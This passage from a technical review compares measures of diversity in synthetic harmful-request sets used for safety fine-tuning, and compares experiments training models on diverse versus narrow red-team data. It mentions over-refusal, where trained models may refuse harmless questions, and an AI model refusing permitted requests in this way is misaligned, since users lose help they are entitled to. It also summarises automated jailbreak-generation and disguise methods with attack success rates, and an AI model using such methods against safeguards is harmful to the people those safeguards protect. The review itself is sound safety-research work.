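A low average similarity can hide clusters of near-copies. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, required a mean cosine similarity below 0.7 within each group of 120 test scenarios. If 93 of the 120 were near-copies of one another, with a similarity of 0.95, and every other pair had a similarity of 0.3, the mean would be 0.69 and the group would pass. The researchers also checked the balance of attack types and read the scenarios, which would probably expose such a group.

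Adding new topics also has little effect on the mean. If a large set is divided equally among k unrelated topics, and requests on the same topic are identical, its mean distance is about 1 − 1/k. Going from 10 topics to 50 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.98.

The Vendi score, from *The Vendi Score* (2022), addresses both problems. It starts from a table K that lists the similarity of every request to every other, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing K by N and taking its eigenvalues gives N numbers, λ₁ to λ_N, that sum to 1 and show how the set divides among independent directions. The score is

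$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

The score runs from 1, when all the requests are identical, to N, when none resembles another, so it is an effective number of distinct requests. In the example with k topics, the score equals k, so it rises from 10 to 50.

Two sets of four requests show how this measure differs from the mean distance. One set consists of two pairs of identical requests, with no similarity between the pairs. In the other, every request has a similarity of 1/3 to every other.

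The set of identical pairs has two distances of 0 and four of 1, which average 4/6, or 0.67. The other set has six distances of 2/3, which also average 0.67. By this measure the sets are equally diverse, although the first contains only two different requests.

For the identical pairs, the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, and the Vendi score is exp(log 2) = 2.0. For the evenly spaced set, the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the score is exp(½ log 2 + ½ log 6) = 3.46.

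A related score shows why the results differ. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to a family modelled on the Hill numbers, which ecologists use to measure the effective number of species. The order-2 version is 1 divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and that sum equals the average squared similarity over all N² entries of K. Squaring makes one similarity of 1 count three times as much as three similarities of 1/3 combined, whereas the mean distance weights the two cases equally. The order-2 scores are 2.0 and 3.0.

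Cluster inertia takes another approach. A program sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters, then adds up the squared distances from each embedding to the centre of its cluster:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert e_i - c_{a(i)}\rVert^2,$$

where c_{a(i)} is the centre of the cluster that contains request i. A high value means that requests differ from their neighbours. With two clusters, the identical pairs score 0 and the evenly spaced set scores 1.33.

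| | Two identical pairs | All similarities 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Vendi score | 2.0 | 3.46 |
| Vendi score, order 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Cluster inertia, two clusters | 0 | 1.33 |

Inertia has serious faults as a general score. It grows with the number of requests because it is a sum, and it falls when the developer chooses more clusters. It also ignores the distance between clusters, so it doesn't change when a cluster of burglary requests moves further from a cluster of forgery requests.

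Wu and colleagues reported inertia for seven safety sets, and the ranking differed sharply from their ranking by Self-BLEU. The attacks written by Anthropic's crowdworkers tied for the lowest Self-BLEU, which suggests varied wording, but had the lowest inertia of all. AART had the most repetitive wording but the third-highest inertia.

BERTScore compares two texts token by token. It matches each token in text x with the most similar token in text y, using embeddings that reflect the context:

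$$P(x,y) = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\cos(x_i,y_j), \qquad \text{BERTScore} = \frac{2\,P(x,y)\,P(y,x)}{P(x,y)+P(y,x)}.$$

|x| is the number of tokens in x. Averaged over all pairs in a set, a high value means that the texts are alike. In the news experiment in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, the average ranged only from 0.67 to 0.70 for all human and machine sources, and it hardly distinguished people from models. Most English texts share enough common words to find close matches, which may explain the narrow range.

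BERTScore may work better when all the texts answer the same prompt. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) had models continue many conversations, eight times each. The pretrained models' continuations scored as more varied than those of the instruction-tuned versions on BERTScore, Self-BLEU and the Vendi score. A coverage grid requires comparing texts across many prompts, where the evidence for BERTScore is weaker.

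Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures more systematically. They built series of 10,000-item datasets in which only one property increased (variety, balance or disparity), then checked whether each score moved in the right direction. They used simulated points and Wikipedia text sorted by topic. Several measures beat the mean pairwise distance on all three properties. Graph Entropy, which connects the embeddings into a network and measures its structure, performed best overall. Disparity was the hardest property to detect. Harmful requests lie closer together than Wikipedia topics do, so the measures may perform worse on a safety set.

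### Coverage

The most direct measure of coverage is the share of planned cells that contain a request:

$$C = \frac{\text{cells with at least one request}}{\text{all cells in the grid}}.$$

A cell with one request adds as much to the share of filled cells as a cell with 500. The share also depends on what counts as a cell. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for testing AI agents, reports covering 98.4% of an agent's tools and all of its environments. Full coverage of each list separately can leave most combinations untested. In a grid of 140 subtopics and five formats, 140 requests can cover every subtopic and every format but only 20% of the 700 pairs.

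Category entropy measures how evenly the requests are spread. If p_c is the share of requests in category c and there are K categories,

$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{K}p_c\log p_c.$$

Entropy H reaches its maximum, log K, when all K categories have the same share. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) divides entropy by log K when choosing items for a benchmark. That makes taxonomies of different sizes easier to compare, but it hides how many categories there are. The exponential, exp(H), gives an effective number of categories. It equals the Vendi score when requests in the same category are counted as identical and requests in different categories as having nothing in common.

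The Gini-Simpson index,

$$G = 1-\sum_{c=1}^{K}p_c^2,$$

is the chance that two requests drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different categories. Higher values again mean a more even spread.

If requests are split evenly among 14 categories, the entropy is log 14 = 2.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the Gini-Simpson index is 1 − 1/14 = 0.93. If two categories instead have 40% of the requests each and the other 12 split the remaining 20% evenly, each of those 12 has 1/60 of the requests. The entropy falls to 0.8 × log 2.5 + 0.2 × log 60 = 1.55 nats, equivalent to about 4.7 equal categories, and the Gini-Simpson index falls to 1 − (2 × 0.4² + 12/60²) = 0.68.

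Suppose six of the 12 small categories then disappear and the other six take over their share:

| | Even set | 80% in two categories | Same, with six categories lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories filled | 100% | 100% | 57% |
| Entropy | 2.64 nats | 1.55 nats | 1.41 nats |
| Effective categories | 14 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Gini-Simpson index | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The share of filled categories does not reflect the imbalance, and the Gini-Simpson index barely changes when six kinds of harm are lost, because squaring small shares makes them almost zero. Entropy changes in both cases, but only slightly for the loss. A developer should therefore also report the number of requests in the smallest category, since rare harms may be the most serious.

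A plan may deliberately give some categories more requests than others. The earlier plan, with 116 requests in one category and about 72 in each of the other 13, has 13.9 effective categories out of a possible 14, so moderate weighting barely lowers this measure. If a plan is more uneven than that, the effective number calculated from its own shares is a better benchmark than the maximum.

Entropy can also cover several features at once. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging synthetic tests of AI agents, calculates it over combinations of attributes, such as a city and a type of attraction. Wang, Maddi and colleagues consider this easier to interpret than the Vendi score, but the developer has to choose the attributes. For a safety set, the equivalent attributes would be harm and format.

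Coverage scores can be circular when the same taxonomy guides both generation and measurement. Damianakis and Psounis raise this problem about their own method, since high coverage may only reflect how the system produced and labelled its attacks, so they added a comparison that uses embeddings and no taxonomy. A developer who relies only on embeddings can also overestimate diversity, because requests that look varied may all fall into one harm category, as they did in some of the searches by Yun and colleagues.

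The choice of taxonomy can even reverse a ranking. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort seven sets into 100 categories and reported entropies of 5.08 to 6.21. The maximum for 100 categories is 4.61 in nats, so these figures must use base-2 logarithms. They also published each set's shares under two coarser taxonomies, which allow the same calculation of effective categories:

| Set | 100 categories | 7 categories | 8 categories |
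|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Core | 74 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 45 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| WildChat | 47 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, looks slightly broader than WildJailbreak under the fine taxonomy and much narrower under the other two. Sexual content makes up 55% of its harmful requests under the seven-category scheme, and the fine taxonomy splits sexual content into ten entries, so much of WildChat's apparent breadth probably comes from variety within one kind of harm. TRIDENT-Core leads under all three taxonomies. This is stronger evidence than its lead under the 100 categories alone, because those categories follow the 14 that guided its generation.

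### What else changes the scores

Different embedding models give different distances between the same texts. In one comparison by Damianakis and Psounis, the distance between two successful attacks was 0.55 with one model and 0.64 with another. A given distance therefore has no fixed meaning, and a difference between two sets is more convincing if it appears with both models.

The embedding may also capture the wrong feature. Two emails about different crimes can have similar embeddings because both are emails. *RedTopic* (2025) reports that one method optimised the diversity of words and sentences but still produced a narrow range of topics. It suggests taking embeddings from a safety classifier, which is trained to recognise malicious goals. These embeddings should separate different harms more clearly, though they may also miss distinctions that the classifier misses.

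Another option is to remove the feature that should not count toward diversity. Damianakis and Psounis replaced each attack's goal, and the names and numbers in it, with placeholders to compare only how the attacks worked. To compare harms instead, a developer could have a model state each request's intent in one plain sentence, then embed that sentence.

Request length affects measures of both wording and meaning, as in Tava's training runs, and it can easily differ between sets. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, WildJailbreak's requests averaged 24 tokens, while the other six sets averaged between 52 and 63. WildJailbreak had the second-highest type-token ratio, which may partly reflect its shorter requests. Comparing only requests of similar length is safer than truncating long ones, because the harmful part may come at the end.

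The number of requests affects the Vendi score even when their average similarity stays the same. If every pair has a similarity of 0.5, the mean distance is 0.5 for any number of requests, but the Vendi score is 19 for 100 requests and 63 for 1,000. With cosine similarity, the score can't exceed the number of values in each embedding, so it eventually levels off. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) finds that samples below 10,000 are not a problem when the similarity function limits the score in this way. With a Gaussian similarity function, which sets no such limit, the score had not leveled off at those sizes.

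Small samples also lower the maximum possible entropy. A sample of 100 requests can fill at most 100 of the grid's 700 cells, so its entropy can't exceed 4.61 nats, compared with 6.55 for the full grid. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) calculates diversity separately for each safety policy and uses every available successful request when a policy has fewer than 1,000. Sample sizes can therefore differ between policies, and the scores may not be comparable.

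Errors by the classifier that assigns categories can make a set look more balanced than it is. For the set with 80% of its requests in two categories, a classifier that assigns a random category to one request in five would raise the entropy from 1.55 to 1.92 nats and the effective number of categories from 4.7 to 6.8. If the classifier instead puts unfamiliar harms into the largest category, the set looks less balanced than it is. Labelling about 200 requests by hand would show which kind of error is more common.

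### Checking that the requests are harmful and realistic

Text that is useless for training can get excellent diversity scores. Words drawn at random from a dictionary rarely repeat, so they do well on the type-token ratio and Self-BLEU. Unrelated sentences from an encyclopedia have a high mean distance and Vendi score, and a classifier that must put each sentence in one of 14 harm categories may spread them across several. Lee and colleagues saw this problem in a generator they tested with a novelty bonus, which produced varied requests that were never effective.

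Wang, Maddi and colleagues therefore measure validity separately from diversity. They conclude that no single measure fully describes the quality of synthetic data. Their data consist of tasks for AI agents, so they check whether the recorded actions and answers complete each task. For a safety set, the equivalent check is whether each request is harmful and whether a person could plausibly send it.

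A safety classifier can estimate the share of harmful requests, but the developer should also read a sample to catch the classifier's mistakes. Kumar, Birur and colleagues reviewed their scenarios by hand and replaced those that were unrealistic or trivial. They also replaced scenarios that drew no concerning response from a well-protected test agent. Developers should be careful about filtering a training set this way, because a request can be realistic and harmful even if one model refuses it.

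Realism is harder to measure automatically. *Jailbreak-Zero* uses GPT-2 fine-tuned on real user prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations. Such a model gives low probability to text unlike those prompts, which helps to find gibberish. But it may also give low probability to a realistic request about a rare harm, or to any request in a language missing from its data. It is therefore better to have a person review low-scoring requests than to delete them automatically.

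*Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) extends the Vendi score to include the quality of each item, which combines quality and diversity in one number. This is useful when a program has to choose the next item, but less useful in a report. If a developer multiplied the Vendi score by the share of usable requests, a set with a score of 40 and half its requests usable would tie with a set with a score of 20 and all its requests usable. It is clearer to remove the unusable requests first, report how many there were, and measure the diversity of the rest.

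### A short report

A developer can describe a set adequately with one measure from each group and a check on quality:

| Part of the report | What to calculate |
|---|---|
| Quality | Share of a hand-read sample that is harmful and realistic; median request length |
| Wording | Self-BLEU, naming the version |
| Meaning | Vendi score with cosine similarity, from two named embedding models |
| Coverage | Effective number of categories and size of the smallest category, under a taxonomy that did not guide generation |

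Self-BLEU is a reasonable choice for measuring diversity of wording because *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* found that it had little correlation with length. Graph Entropy did best in the tests by Su and colleagues, but the Vendi score is easier to interpret because it gives the effective number of distinct requests in the set. Neither of these two scores necessarily predicts how well a trained model refuses.

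Samples should be the same size for every set, for example 1,000 usable requests drawn at random. Repeating the draw 20 times and reporting the range will show whether a difference between sets is larger than the variation from sampling. If one set has only 400 usable requests, every sample should have 400.

A developer can run the same calculations on human-written requests for reference. Comparing a new set only with other generated sets could lead the developer to overestimate its diversity. Li and colleagues show why. The test questions for one of their datasets came from a language model, and all four generated sets were more diverse than those questions by the embedding score.

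Anthropic's crowdworker attacks are an obvious reference for diversity of wording and meaning, but they have gaps, so the planned grid is a better standard for coverage.

The three scores can also help locate a problem. If the wording is as varied as in the human set but the Vendi score is much lower, the generator is probably rephrasing a few ideas, and more detailed subtopics may help. If the Vendi score is high but there are few effective categories, the requests vary within a few harms, and the developer should direct the next batch to the categories with the fewest requests.

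## Experiments that compare diverse and narrow training sets

A diversity score describes the requests in a training set, but developers also need to know how the set changes the target model. They can test this directly by training copies of one model on sets that differ in variety, then comparing the copies' attack success rates (ASR). For a fair comparison, the sets should be the same size, have equally good replies, and contain requests that the target is equally likely to answer before training. No experiment described here clearly meets all of these conditions.

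### Seven sets of 3,000 requests

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, separately on each of seven datasets. One was their own TRIDENT-Edge, a version of TRIDENT-Core in which six jailbreak methods disguise the requests. The others were AART, WildJailbreak, WildChat, the attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers, SafeRLHF (which a model wrote from a list of risks), and AttaQ (which draws partly on Wikipedia's descriptions of crimes). AART has only 3,000 requests, so they cut every dataset to that size.

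GPT-4o-mini scored the harm in each reply from 1 to 5, and ASR here is the share of replies that scored a 5. The results on six of the tests were as follows:

| Training set | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | SC-Safety (Chinese) | AdvBench, disguised | XSTest, disguised | EdgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 25% | 35% | 44% | 41% | 85% |
| AART | 2% | 10% | 13% | 15% | 11% | 34% |
| AttaQ | 1% | 7% | 16% | 19% | 16% | 29% |
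| Crowdworker attacks | 7% | 23% | 28% | 46% | 35% | 69% |
| SafeRLHF | 4% | 19% | 22% | 23% | 6% | 47% |
| WildJailbreak | 9% | 7% | 6% | 14% | 8% | 21% |
| WildChat | 7% | 20% | 11% | 29% | 11% | 26% |
| TRIDENT-Edge | 2% | 9% | 8% | 9% | 3% | 18% |

Wu and colleagues report that TRIDENT-Edge reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by 20% compared with the next-best set, WildJailbreak. Much of that lead comes from three tests that resemble TRIDENT-Edge, and it came first on all of them. EdgeBench consists of requests from TRIDENT-Edge. For the other two tests, Wu and colleagues disguised requests from AdvBench and XSTest with two of the six methods used to build TRIDENT-Edge.

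On each of the other three tests, which the researchers used unchanged, at least one other training set did slightly better than TRIDENT-Edge. TRIDENT-Edge averaged 6.3% across the three and WildJailbreak averaged 7.3%, but with only one training run per set, that gap is too small to mean much.

Results from two other models are more favourable to TRIDENT-Edge. On StrongREJECT, Gemma 7B's ASR was 18% after training on TRIDENT-Edge and 49% after training on WildJailbreak. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 8% and 15%. But the advantage isn't consistent. On JailbreakV, another collection of disguised requests, Gemma's ASR was 24% with one set and 26% with the other.

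The crowdworker attacks did worst almost everywhere, although their wording is among the most varied of the seven sets. The replies are a likely reason. Four of the other sets came without replies, so Wu and colleagues generated replies with the pipeline they used for their own data. The crowdworker set apparently kept its original replies, which came from chatbots that the workers were trying to make misbehave. A model trained on such replies might not learn to refuse, even if the requests are varied.

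Of the six earlier sets, WildJailbreak, which includes disguised requests, gave the lowest ASR on EdgeBench and on the disguised AdvBench requests, but the highest on HarmBench, whose requests are plain. The average harm score on HarmBench was slightly higher after training on WildJailbreak (2.37) than before (2.29). When the size of a set is fixed, including disguised requests may leave too few plain ones.

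### Changing one kind of variety at a time

Wu and colleagues also ran three ablations, experiments that remove one feature at a time to see what it contributes. They reduced the variety of wording, harms or jailbreak tactics in their own data.

One experiment on wording compared 3,000 requests from TRIDENT-Core with two more repetitive versions of the same size. For the first version, the uncensored generator rewrote the requests in simpler vocabulary. The second was made up of requests selected because they shared many word sequences.

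| Training set | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | SC-Safety | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 25% | 35% | 27% |
| TRIDENT-Core | 13% | 14% | 14% | 12% |
| Simpler vocabulary | 20% | 17% | 19% | 19% |
| Overlapping requests | 18% | 20% | 23% | 19% |

The two repetitive versions hardly changed ASR on HarmBench, and on average they gave about half the improvement of the original. Side effects of how each version was made could explain this. Requests that share many word sequences often concern the same harm, so selecting them probably narrowed the topics too, and rewriting can soften a request or lose its details. But two quite different ways of reducing variety had much the same result, which makes it more plausible that wording itself matters.

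The larger comparison had the opposite result. AART had the most repetitive wording of the seven sets, yet the model trained on it had an ASR of 2% on HarmBench, 10% on StrongREJECT and 13% on SC-Safety. All three are lower than for the model trained on TRIDENT-Core, the set with the most varied wording and the most even spread of harms. The untrained model's scores on these tests are the same in both experiments, and the same pipeline produced the replies for both sets. Repetitive wording therefore doesn't prevent a set from working well, and some other property of AART must have made up for the repetition.

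An experiment on harm diversity compared a model trained on two of TRIDENT-Core's 14 harm categories with one trained on all 14. Both training sets used requests of 20 to 50 tokens. When tested on TRIDENT-Core requests, both models were safer in every category than the model before this training. The model trained on two categories did somewhat better than the other on those two and worse on the rest.

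This is the easiest of the three ablations to interpret, because the requests come from one generator and are of similar length. It suggests that refusals generalize only partly beyond the harms in the training set. However, the test requests come from the same generator, so the narrow model may have learned the generator's style as well as the harm. If so, its refusals would generalize less well to requests from real users.

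The experiment on jailbreak tactics compared TRIDENT-Edge, which mixes six methods, with two versions of a sample of TRIDENT-Core, each disguised with a different method.

| Training set | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | AdvBench, disguised | XSTest, disguised | DAN | JailbreakV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 25% | 44% | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| First method only | 8% | 17% | 49% | 12% | 30% | 28% |
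| Second method only | 7% | 18% | 36% | 20% | 26% | 24% |
| Six methods | 2% | 9% | 9% | 3% | 20% | 19% |

Other people wrote the jailbreaks in DAN and JailbreakV, so these collections are better evidence than the two tests whose prompts Wu and colleagues disguised. The mixed set still came first on DAN and JailbreakV, but by a smaller margin.

The XSTest prompts are disguised with the first tactic in the table, and the model in the second row was trained on exactly that tactic. Its ASR on XSTest was 12%, while the model trained on the mixture had 3%. This is odd, because if variety of tactics were the only difference between the models, the one trained on the matching tactic should have done at least as well.

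A likely explanation is that the requests in the mixed set were also harder. Wu and colleagues included a disguised request in TRIDENT-Edge only if it got past Llama 3.1 8B, the model they later trained. Before training, that model gave replies with the highest harm score to 85% of the requests from TRIDENT-Edge and 31% of those from TRIDENT-Core. Wu and colleagues describe no such selection for the single-method sets.

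Wu and colleagues say that all three sets share the same underlying requests, but this is also uncertain. The figures for the mixed set are identical to those in the seven-set comparison on all five tests that the two experiments share, so the researchers may have reused the model from that comparison. If they did, the underlying requests were not the same.

### Even coverage with few examples

Bianchi and colleagues found in 2023 that 500 to 1,000 safety examples were enough to make a small model much safer. A random sample that small can easily miss some kinds of harm. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested whether spreading the examples evenly across kinds of harm helps.

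One experiment used 2,483 pairs that Bianchi and colleagues had built. A language model assigned harm categories to each pair. The experiment then sampled between 50 and 1,000 pairs, either at random or in equal numbers from each category (stratified sampling), added them to 20,000 ordinary instructions, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, on the combined set.

A scoring model rated the harmfulness of each reply to 700 BeaverTails requests on a scale from 0 to 4. ASR is the attack success rate on disguised requests from SALAD-Bench, a large public test. The last column shows a third method, which took an equal number of pairs from each category but used only pairs in which the reply refuses a harmful request.

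| Examples | Harmfulness, random | Harmfulness, stratified | ASR, random | ASR, stratified | ASR, stratified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 50.7% ± 2.5 | 49.5% ± 1.8 | 46.9% ± 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 38.7% ± 3.3 | 37.1% ± 4.5 | 31.4% ± 4.1 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 27.4% ± 3.7 | 23.4% ± 1.1 | 20.4% ± 3.0 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 14.4% ± 2.1 | 13.3% ± 1.9 | 11.9% ± 1.5 |
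| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 8.7% ± 0.9 | 8.4% ± 0.6 | 7.8% ± 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% ± 0.9 | 6.4% ± 0.6 | 6.3% ± 0.7 |

Without any safety examples, the harmfulness score was 2.37 and ASR was about 58%. Random sampling therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and stratified sampling adds a little. Stratified sampling helped most at 150 examples, where its ASR was 4 points lower than that of random sampling, but the ranges around the two averages overlap. At 350 examples, random sampling had a slightly lower ASR (10.5% against 10.7%).

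Going from 150 to 250 random examples cuts ASR by 13 points, or about 0.13 points per example. The 4-point cut from even coverage is about what 30 more random examples would achieve. The estimate is the same using harmfulness scores. Even coverage is useful if each example needs a careful human check, but not if a model can write another 30 in a minute.

The replies mattered about as much as the categories. Some pairs in the pool have a harmless request, and others have a safe reply that isn't a refusal. At 100 examples, covering the categories evenly lowered ASR by 1.6 points, and keeping only refusals of harmful requests lowered it by another 5.6 points. Because this filter removes harmless requests, the second comparison changes the requests as well as the replies.

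Pham and colleagues also tried choosing the most typical examples in each category, those with embeddings closest to the category's average. This keeps the categories but reduces variety within them. With 100 examples, it gave an ASR of 28.6%, well below the 37.1% for stratified sampling. With 1,000, it gave 8.7%, which was worse than random sampling. Typical examples may be a good start for a tiny set, while a larger set also needs less typical examples. Each figure comes from a single run, so the pattern needs confirmation.

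The experiment's strengths are that it keeps the target model, the pool and the number of examples fixed, and that it tests on requests from other sources. But the pool comes from the crowdworker attacks, which have gaps, and sampling evenly from it can't add a harm that it lacks. At 1,000 examples, each method uses about 40% of the pool, so the two samples share many examples. Comparing a broad pool with a narrow one could show a larger effect.

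Wang, Tu and colleagues took selection much further with STAR-1. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote a line of reasoning and a reply for each of their 40,961 deduplicated requests, and only 2,368 got full marks from GPT-4o for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. To get from there to 1,000, they repeatedly removed the request with the highest value of

$$P(x)=\begin{cases} p_s\,p_c & \text{if } p_s \ge \bar p_s \text{ and } p_c \ge \bar p_c,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

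where p_s is the share of the set that comes from the same source as request x, p_c is the share in the same harm category, and the bars mark averages.

Suppose one source supplies 20% of the set and one category holds 25%, both above average. A request from that source in that category has a value of 0.05, so the rule is likely to remove it. A request from the same source in a category that holds only 5% has a value of 0 and stays. The rule thins out the most common combinations of source and category and keeps requests about rare harms.

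The researchers trained five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the 1,000 examples. On four safety tests, the average share of unsafe replies fell from 64.2% to 9.7% for the smallest model, from 54.6% to 6.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 44.3% to 5.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Scores on five reasoning tests fell by 1.1% on average.

These results show that 1,000 examples can be enough, but they don't isolate the effect of variety. Wang, Tu and colleagues conclude from their ablations that STAR-1 succeeded largely because of the reasoning in its replies and the strict quality filter, both of which concern the replies more than the requests.

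### Training on requests found by search

The search methods produce sets that differ widely in variety, which allows a stronger contrast. Lee and colleagues took 1,024 requests from each of six methods and had the target, Gemma-2b-it, write a refusal to each. They fine-tuned six copies of the target, one on each set, and tested every copy on requests from all six methods. The copy trained on requests from their own method, a GFlowNet followed by smoothing, did best, and none of the other five could withstand that method's requests.

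The sets differ greatly in how many of their requests the target answered harmfully before training. Success rates from the same paper give rough numbers:

| Source of the 1,024 requests | Success rate | Requests that drew a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Generator shown a few examples | 18.3% | 187 |
| Generator trained to imitate known requests | 3.9% | 40 |
| Reward maximisation | 98.5% | 1,008, almost all the same |
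| Novelty bonus | 0% | 0 |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 118 |
| GFlowNet with smoothing | 85.2% | 872 |

Only the last set has many different requests that the target needed to learn to refuse. The novelty-bonus set mostly trained the target to refuse requests it already handled safely, so that set's failure is not evidence against variety. Tests that use the novelty-bonus requests, or the single repeated request from reward maximisation, have the same problem because they are easy to pass.

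Yun and colleagues ran a similar experiment with better-matched sets. They used four targets with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, took 1,024 requests from each method, and repeated everything three times. One of the methods, Active Attacks, is their own. The table shows ASR averaged over the four targets, with a row for each training set and a column for each source of test requests.

| Training set | Reward maximisation | Novelty bonus | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
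|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 81.5% | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| Generator shown a few examples | 71.8% | 49.0% | 81.0% | 82.7% |
| Generator trained to imitate | 64.8% | 48.1% | 74.4% | 76.7% |
| Reward maximisation | 0.0% | 17.0% | 37.2% | 55.0% |
| Novelty bonus | 13.4% | 0.0% | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| GFlowNet | 6.6% | 16.4% | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| Active Attacks | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Training on a set from any reward-based method almost eliminated successful attacks by that method, even when the set was little more than one request repeated. A test drawn from the same source as the training data therefore can't show whether the set is diverse or narrow. The useful tests use requests from other methods, and Active Attacks did far better than its rivals in those.

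The first row makes this experiment more convincing than the one by Lee and colleagues. Before training, requests from the four reward-based methods succeeded 82% to 97% of the time, and those from Active Attacks were not the most successful. Initial success rates therefore can't explain the lead of Active Attacks. But its later rounds find requests that still work after the target has had some safety fine-tuning. These may be harder in a way that success against the original target doesn't measure, so variety may not be the only reason for the lead.

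The individual results also vary widely between runs. Against Gemma 3 4B trained on the GFlowNet set, Active Attacks requests succeeded 26% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 37 points. For the smallest target, Yun and colleagues highlight a ratio of about 440: 31.28% of Active Attacks requests succeeded against the GFlowNet-trained model, and 0.07% of GFlowNet requests succeeded against the model trained on Active Attacks. The 0.07% figure is less than one request in 1,024. One more success across the three runs would have changed the ratio by more than 100, so the difference of 31 points is the better summary.

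They then used requests found by attacking the smallest target, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to train nine other models. For Llama-3.3-70B, the largest, average ASR was 0.7% with the Active Attacks set, 29.5% with the GFlowNet set, and 28.2% with requests from an untrained generator shown a few examples. For this model, the narrower GFlowNet set was no better than requests that had hardly ever worked on the small target. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, since both the GFlowNet and Active Attacks sets brought its ASR below 1%.

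Over-refusal could explain part of all these gains. Training on nearly identical requests from reward maximisation reduced ASR on GFlowNet requests from 96.6% to 37.2%. The models may have learned something general about harm, or they may have started refusing questions of any kind. Yun and colleagues found that their model's scores hardly changed on six tests of general ability, such as school mathematics, but those tests don't include harmless questions that sound dangerous. Some requests in the Active Attacks set are nearly harmless, such as the question about treating tetanus, and refusing them counts as a success.

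The experiment by Zhao and colleagues has the best controls of the three, although its target model is the weakest. They trained an instruction-following version of GPT-2 on separate sets of requests generated by plain reward maximisation, the older novelty-bonus method, and their own method, DiveR-CT. They kept only requests that had drawn harmful replies and paired each with a random choice from 50 stock refusals. Each set also contained two ordinary instructions for every harmful request.

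They also chose settings that gave the two novelty-rewarding methods similar success rates, 69.2% for the novelty bonus and 68.6% for DiveR-CT. On a version of the Vendi score that measures diversity of meaning, DiveR-CT scored 0.123 and the novelty bonus 0.084. They tested the trained models on three separate public collections, AdvBench, AART and SAP. The model trained on DiveR-CT's requests was the safest, followed by the one trained on novelty-bonus requests and then the one trained on requests from reward maximisation.

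This is the order we would expect if variety helped, and neither the replies nor a higher success rate explains the difference between the first two. But GPT-2 is very small and had little safety training to build on, and the experiment's general-ability tests don't measure over-refusal.

### What else differs between the sets

Across these experiments, the more diverse set often has another advantage:

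| Experiment | Requests equally hard for the target | Replies from the same source | Tests from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, seven sets | Unknown | For five of the seven | Partly |
| Wu and colleagues, tactics | Probably not | Yes | Partly |
| Pham and colleagues | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Yun and colleagues | Roughly, for reward-based methods | Yes | No |
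| Zhao and colleagues | Roughly, for two of three methods | Yes | Yes |

Harder requests are the most serious problem because they could produce a large effect even if variety had none. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the best set had about seven times as many requests that the target still answered as the set from the GFlowNet alone. With the random samples drawn by Pham and colleagues, ASR fell from 38.7% with 100 examples to 7.1% with 1,000, and only the number of examples changed. Their model and tests were different, but a shortage of useful examples could plausibly account for much of the difference that Lee and colleagues found.

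The effects of variety and difficulty are hard to separate because the same process tends to produce both. A search that finds many kinds of weakness also collects many requests that succeed against the model, and keeping only successful requests favours whichever method found the most. Other explanations for a training set's advantage, such as better replies or test requests that closely match it, are easier to rule out. A developer can have one model write all the replies and take test requests only from sources that contributed to none of the training sets.

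To separate the effect of variety from that of difficulty, a developer could build four training sets of the same size: narrow and easy, narrow and hard, diverse and easy, and diverse and hard. A request would count as hard if the target model answered it harmfully before training. Narrow sets would cover two harm categories instead of 14. Comparing models trained on diverse and narrow sets of the same difficulty would then show the effect of variety. The developer should also test each model on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to check for over-refusal.

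Pham and colleagues' results varied by several points between random draws, so each of the four sets needs repeated draws. Five draws per set would take 20 training runs. Wang, Tu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on their 1,000 examples in 45 minutes on eight GPUs. At that rate, the 20 runs would take about 15 hours.

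## Whether a diversity score predicts refusal of new kinds of request

A developer who uses a diversity score to choose between two training sets assumes that a higher score predicts better refusal of unfamiliar harmful requests. That assumption could be wrong even if, as seems likely, training on a broad set improves such refusals more than training on a narrow one.

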